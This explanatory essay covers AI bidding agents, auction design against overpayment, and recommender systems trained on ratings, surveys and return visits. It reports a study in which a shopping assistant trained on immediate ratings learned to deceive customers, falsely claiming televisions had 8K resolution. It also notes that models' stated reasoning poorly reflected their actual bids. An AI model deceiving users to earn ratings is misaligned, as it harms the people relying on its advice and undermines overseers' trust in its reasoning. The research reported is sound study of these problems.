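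Four of the five models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with common values than with private ones under both payment rules. GPT-5-mini's errors rose to 15 percent in second-price auctions and 30 percent in first-price ones. Bidding well with private values therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will allow for the winner's curse, though these models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

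eBay's advice against sniping also had no effect on GPT-4o's bidding. The winner's decisive bid came in the last period in 19 of 30 simulated auctions with a hard close, compared with 2 of 30 with a soft close. People who bid by hand would face the same last-second bids from AI agents as they do from sniping software.

Some agents make mistakes that few people would. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game of bidding and bargaining, several models raised their own bid in more than 74 percent of rounds when nobody had bid against them. One raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds without a rival. The maximum bid should therefore be enforced by ordinary software that the model can't override, not just written in its instructions.

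Simpler formats help language models as well as people. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B bid an average of $5.30 below its value for the item in sealed auctions, but only $0.30 below when the price rose on a clock. Setting out the possible payoffs roughly halved the models' errors, while asking them to think about their opponents made their play worse overall. The researchers chose models that still made mistakes, since more capable models already bid almost correctly.

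The models' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. When changes improved the bidding, the models' stated plans did not show a similar gain in understanding of the auction. A company that checks an agent by reading its reasoning could therefore approve a bad bidder or reject a good one. It would do better to test the agent in auctions where the correct bid is known.

Such tests are easy to write. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tests small reasoning models in an auction where winners pay their own bid. Each model receives the item's value and a short list of possible bids, each with its chance of winning. Suppose the item is worth $50, and bids of $20, $30 and $40 have a 40, 70 and 90 percent chance of winning. The expected profits are $12, $14 and $9, so the agent should bid $30. The small models sometimes choose the wrong bid, although a calculator finds the right one every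 time.

Passing a bidding test once doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep bidding well. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), 17 agents made the profit-maximizing bid at all 25 values tested in a simple first-price auction. But the paper warns that a provider can change an agent's behaviour by updating the model without telling anyone.

For an ordinary second-price sale with a known maximum, there is little reason to let a language model choose the bid. The model could find the right listing and leave the bidding to simple proxy software. If the agent asks for more money each time somebody outbids it, the user has to answer the same message as before.

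### Who decided that I needed protecting?

Some bidders will object that they are adults, that they enjoy a fast contest, and that a platform shouldn't decide how much excitement is good for them. The objection has some merit, since a slower ending makes the auction less enjoyable for everyone who likes a fast one, including people who have never overpaid.

The platform already decides how long the clock runs, what the outbid message contains and whether the shop price is visible. Keeping the current settings is also a decision, usually made with revenue in mind. Showing bidders a lower shop price doesn't take away any options, since someone who thinks winning is worth an extra $12 can still pay it.

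That reply justifies only some remedies. It is a good defence of giving bidders information, and a fairly good one of limits they choose themselves, though even these let what Dana wants on Monday override what she wants on Friday. If neither wish is more truly hers, the best defence of a binding limit is that she agreed to it knowing what it would do, and that it soon expires. Compulsory limits and slower clocks need better evidence of harm, because they also restrict people who never asked for help. Where possible, a site could run both fast and slow sales and let bidders choose between them before bidding starts.

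### Choosing for a trading card site

Suppose a site auctions trading cards and takes a commission of 8 percent. Each card is also available on the site at a posted price. Before 1,000 of its sales, the site privately asked bidders for the most they would pay for the card, and how much extra they would pay to win it at auction. It then recorded three things:

- 300 winners had raised their bid after being outbid.
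- 200 winners paid more than the posted price, by $8 on average including postage.
- 12 percent of those 200 left the site within three months, compared with 8 percent of similar winners who hadn't overpaid.

An overpayment earns the site an extra 64 cents. If each customer who leaves would have brought in $30, overpayment costs the site money once it drives away more than 2.1 percent of the people affected. Here it drives away 4 percent, so the site has a financial reason to reduce overpayment.

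The 300 rebids alone are weak evidence, because many of those winners may have started low. The site needs to look at the 200 who overpaid. In its records, 120 of them were never shown the posted price. Another 50 had seen it and exceeded the total they had given beforehand. The remaining 30 had also seen it, but stayed within what they had said winning was worth to them.

The site tries three changes, each on a separate but similar set of 1,000 sales:

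| Change | Overpayments prevented | Buyers save | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price beside the bid button | 60 of 120 | $480 | Checking that listings match |
| Earlier maximum in the outbid message | 15 of 50 | $120 | Almost none |
| 60-second extensions instead of 10-second ones | 20 of 50 | $160 | 333 hours of bidders' time |

The last figure assumes that longer extensions add five minutes to each sale, with four people watching. On that assumption, the extensions save buyers about 48 cents per hour of waiting. The site should adopt the first two changes, drop the third, and not intervene with the 30 satisfied winners.

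If the same 200 overpayments had different causes, the site should make a different choice. Suppose 150 of those buyers had seen the posted price and bid above their own maximum. Longer extensions might then prevent 60 overpayments instead of 20, but buyers would still save only $1.44 for each hour of waiting. The site would do better to try a sealed maximum, which ends the late bidding contest without making buyers wait longer.

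## Changing what the system learns from, and checking the result

Showing the posted price beside the bid button may not help for long if the trading card site's software still learns to increase bidding. If the software chooses which sales to promote, it could favor cards with no matching posted price. The site would also have to change what the software learns from, and then check whether its users are better off.

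### Ratings given after the outcome

A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation records how well the user expects the advice to turn out, so a chatbot can earn one by giving good advice or by making the user too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models playing a shopping assistant and its customers. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that lacked the feature the customer needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

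When the researchers trained the assistant on ratings given right after the conversation, the ratings rose while the true scores fell below zero. In one case, the assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when none did.

In the second version, the simulated customer saw how the purchase turned out before rating the conversation. Ratings and true scores now rose together. Training still used the ratings as choices between two conversations, but false promises no longer led to better ratings. A study with real people also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction with the assistant trained this way.

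An auction site wouldn't need to simulate the outcome, because it could ask winners a week after delivery and train on that answer instead of on the sale. But a buyer who never learns about a cheaper listing will still rate the purchase highly, however long the site waits. The timing of the question can also exclude the people who matter most. If a platform asks about a user's last session at the start of the next one, anyone who regretted the session enough to stay away never sees the question. Some platforms do this, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

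### Surveys that train a predictor

Too few people answer surveys for platforms to rank a feed directly from the responses, so platforms train a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works for Facebook's short videos. The app asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce the answers to yes or no and train a small model to predict them from the main system's predictions. Videos with a high predicted score then get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down.

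When Facebook's earlier rules identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent, so a platform can ask people what they like without losing activity. Still, matching someone's interests is a low standard, because a person trying to give up card breaks could truthfully rate a video of one 5 on that question.

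In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, compared that question with two others: whether the video was worth the viewer's time, and how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more like it. The question about returning best predicted whether people came back the next day, so the researchers built it into the ranking. That is sensible for a company that wants return visits, but a viewer who answers "very likely" may be predicting a habit without approving of it. The question about time seems closer to a considered preference.

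The predictions can also be poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model explains about 4 percent of the variation. Errors that large make the system prone to the optimizer's curse, in which the options with the highest predictions tend to be overestimated.

Creators can't easily flood a survey the way they can flood a post with likes, because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. The platform has more room to cheat. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a change it already wanted to make.

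### Return visits with the impulse removed

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use return visits instead of answers. They assume that a tempting session brings people back soon or not at all, while a useful one keeps bringing them back for longer. In their model, each past session adds this much to the rate at which a user visits:

*α*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁*s*) + *α*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂*s*)

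Here *s* is the time since the session, *α*₁ is the average number of extra visits the session triggers through impulse, and *α*₂ is the average number it triggers through usefulness. *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the rates at which these two effects fade, and *β*₁ is larger.

Suppose a tempting video and a useful one each trigger 0.4 extra visits, with *β*₁ at 4 per day and *β*₂ at 1 per day. The visits come at different times:

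| Extra visits | First 6 hours | Rest of the first day | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting video | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Useful video | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The method fits both curves to each user's history and ranks videos by the slow one. A platform that counted only quick returns would promote the tempting video. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough visits will reveal both curves, provided the model is right.

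That condition is demanding because the proof requires that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, whereas real recommenders respond to every visit. The researchers tested the method only on data simulated from their own model, and they say that it leaves out long-term addiction. This omission matters because behaviour alone can't establish what counts as a mistake. The method assumes that whatever fades slowly is useful, so a habit that lasts for weeks, as in the phone experiment, would be counted as useful too.

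Plain counts of return visits are weaker still. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people came back a median of about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. Heavy users have long sessions and short gaps between them, so this pattern could appear even if no session affected the next. A platform can also produce returns by sending more notifications, and unhappy users may come back because they have to. In a study of an AI coding tool, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.15 between the sentiment of people's prompts and whether they returned.

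### Choices made in advance, and instructions

A site can also ask people to choose before they are tempted, for example by setting a maximum bid in advance or picking the evening's videos at lunchtime. It can then train its system on those choices or give them more weight than clicks. Many sites already record something similar when people save an item for later.

Pinterest, a site where people collect images and ideas, goes further and trains its recommender on whether people return to what they saved, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). This filters out things people save and forget. Revisits drop sharply over the first three days, but for topics such as home decor and event planning, people tended to come back three to six days after saving. A system that stopped counting after two days would undervalue those topics. Like ratings, advance choices can reflect what people feel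 they ought to like, and creators can gain by urging people to save their posts.

Instructions are more direct. A user can press "see less like this" or type a request in ordinary language, as in *CTRL-Rec* (2025). The system can adjust its rankings immediately or use the instructions as training data. Facebook trained its system on clicks of the small X that dismisses a post. According to Cunningham and colleagues, adding predicted dislikes to the ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3 percent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent.

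But on most platforms, only a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. Defaults matter far more. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. Some people also report or block posts to stop others from seeing them, so platforms limit how much these signals count or give each user a trust score.

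### How far ahead a user has to plan

When a recommender gives users no control to adjust, they can steer it only by refusing what it offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* works out when that is worth the effort. In one of its examples, someone wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The user tends to leave the singer's music on for longer once it is playing, so a system that maximizes engagement favors it. The system plays the singer by default if enough other users really do want to hear those songs.

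Say a calm track is worth 10 to the user and one of the singer's is worth 8. Refusing the first recommendation gains the user nothing at that moment, but it persuades the system to play calm music from then on. Over *T* recommendations, refusing is worth 10(*T* − 1) and accepting is worth 8*T*, so refusing pays only if *T* is more than 5. In general, the user has to look further ahead than

*r*_calm/(*r*_calm − *r*_singer)

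recommendations, where *r* is what each kind of music is worth to the user. If the singer's tracks are worth 9, the threshold rises to 10. Someone who thinks only four tracks ahead will accept the singer every time, and the log will show a contented fan.

Now add a button that signals disinterest and costs the user 1 in effort. The user can press it and still accept some of the singer's tracks. If those tracks keep the user listening twice as long as calm ones, the user can accept them just under half the time without making them worth recommending. The first step is then worth about 3 (half of 8, minus 1) instead of zero, and steering pays once *T* is more than 3.5. The button has reduced the foresight required by 30 percent:

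(*r*_singer/*r*_calm) × (*L*_calm/*L*_singer) − *c*/*r*_calm = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3

*L* is how long each kind of music keeps the user listening, and *c* is the effort of pressing the button. If *c* were 4, the button would save nothing, so a site that hides the button three menus deep has more or less removed it.

Real users probably have to plan further ahead than this. The model assumes users know what each track is worth to them, and that the system starts with an accurate description of how each type of user behaves, so the system can learn a lot from a single refusal.

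### When behaviour is the better evidence

Surveys and instructions rely on people to report their wishes accurately, and people often don't. Workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. They also got different answers when they asked whether a post made the respondent angry than when they asked whether it would make people in general angry. Some people answer in ways that make them look good, which may explain some of the coins that young Americans gave to reliable news sources.

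Most people don't answer surveys. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that sends volunteers a news newsletter and a short weekly survey. Its team was looking into whether it needed incentives to get more readers to respond. Payment would probably bring in more answers, including some from people who answer carelessly just to get paid.

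Researchers can give more weight to the kinds of people who seldom respond, as Bakhshi and colleagues did using age, region and activity. If light users are half the audience but only a fifth of respondents, each of their answers counts four times as much as a heavy user's. This works if the light users who answer resemble those who don't. Someone too embarrassed to answer a question about last night's spending may look just like the respondents in all the other data, in which case weighting can't correct for the missing answer.

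Behaviour is better evidence when the choice is familiar, the alternatives are visible and the person soon finds out how the choice turned out. A shop learns more from someone buying the same coffee every month than it would from a survey. Behaviour also helps with tastes that people can't put into words, which may be why choices worked better than prompts in Ellis and Huang's experiment. The better source can vary even within one feed, since Twitter's ranking narrowly matched what readers said they wanted for tweets in general but not for political ones. A music service could reasonably learn which songs to play from what people listen to, and ask them in advance when to stop.

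### Testing the redesign

A company has to judge a redesign by a measure it didn't use in training. If it trained the model on survey answers, for example, it would expect those answers to improve.

The company should name its welfare measure before the test begins. If it checks twelve independent measures at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will appear to change when nothing has. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes two standards for recommending an outing. One requires a high enough probability that the trip will be worthwhile. The other requires that the user's expected loss compared with the best alternative be small. A good restaurant across town can pass the first and fail the second if an equally good café is next door. If neither standard can be met, the system recommends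 nothing. Uğurel and Yabe tested these rules in a simulation because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the recommendation.

A real test needs a randomly chosen control group that keeps the old version. It also needs a measure narrow enough for the change to have a detectable effect on it. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.05 four times out of five takes about 6,300 people in each group. Spending on purchases that people later regret would probably change more.

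The test should last longer than the one or two weeks that platforms usually allow before a launch. When Facebook removed some quality checks from one group's ranking, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. Both companies would have drawn the wrong conclusion even about activity from a short test, and harm to users may take longer to appear. The final count should include people who left, since regret can disappear from a survey because the users who felt it are gone, even if the gap between what users do and what is good for them remains.

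Finally, the company should report what happened to the users who did worst. Suppose an auction site tries a new format with these results:

| | 95% of users | 5% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in welfare | +$1 | −$30 | −$0.55 |
| Weekly bids before | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weekly bids after | 10 | 30 | 11 |

Activity rises by 10 percent, and all of the increase comes from people who are losing money. The typical user is a dollar better off, and if the site surveyed everyone, 95 percent could truthfully say the change had helped.

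Even the average is easy to get wrong. If half of the losers leave before the site measures welfare, the remaining users have an average gain of about 21 cents. A random sample of 100 users would also show an average gain about a quarter of the time, because it would happen to include three or fewer losers.

The site can't identify the harmed users just by looking for the worst results in the new format, since some people do badly in any format. It should compare the worst-off 5 percent under each format, or choose types of users to compare, such as heavy spenders, before the test starts. If the heavy spenders are the ones losing $30, the site could keep the new format for everyone else.

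### A reminder to go to sleep

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The experiment had a very large control group and a long follow-up, but it did not measure welfare. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 percent of its users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder appeared in their feed.

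The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. That week, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75 percent *higher* than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18 percent higher. Most of the treatment group never got a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. The researchers estimate that receiving one because of the experiment raised a person's late-night use by 93 percent. Eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

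They attribute this to what they call forced exploration. A recommender that estimates someone has little interest in celebrities rarely shows them any, so it gets little data that could correct a wrong estimate. The reminders, which were meant to get people to go to bed, broke this pattern by giving the recommender better information about how to keep them up. Some people watched the reminders, and the system counted that as a sign of interest and changed what it showed them afterwards.

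Several findings support this explanation. The treatment group's feeds shifted toward games, anime and other categories popular with fans of celebrity content, and the shift outlasted the campaign. Viewing of live streams, which the experiment didn't touch, stayed the same. People who never opened the app at night weren't affected either.

The theory also predicts the largest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers also can't fully rule out that friendly celebrities simply made people like the platform more. Because the recommender learns from all its users together, the control group's feeds may also have shifted, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one.

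The campaign clearly failed at its stated purpose, but the researchers describe its effect on welfare as an open question because they measured only behaviour. Some users may have lost sleep they needed, and others may have found videos they liked better. The researchers suggest that future experiments include surveys or measures of well-being.

To help test the explanation, the platform could show a third group of users the reminders but keep their responses out of the training data. If late-night use fell in this group but rose among users whose responses were used for training, the reminder itself would have worked and the recommender's learning would have reversed its effect. The platform could also ask all three groups how they had slept.
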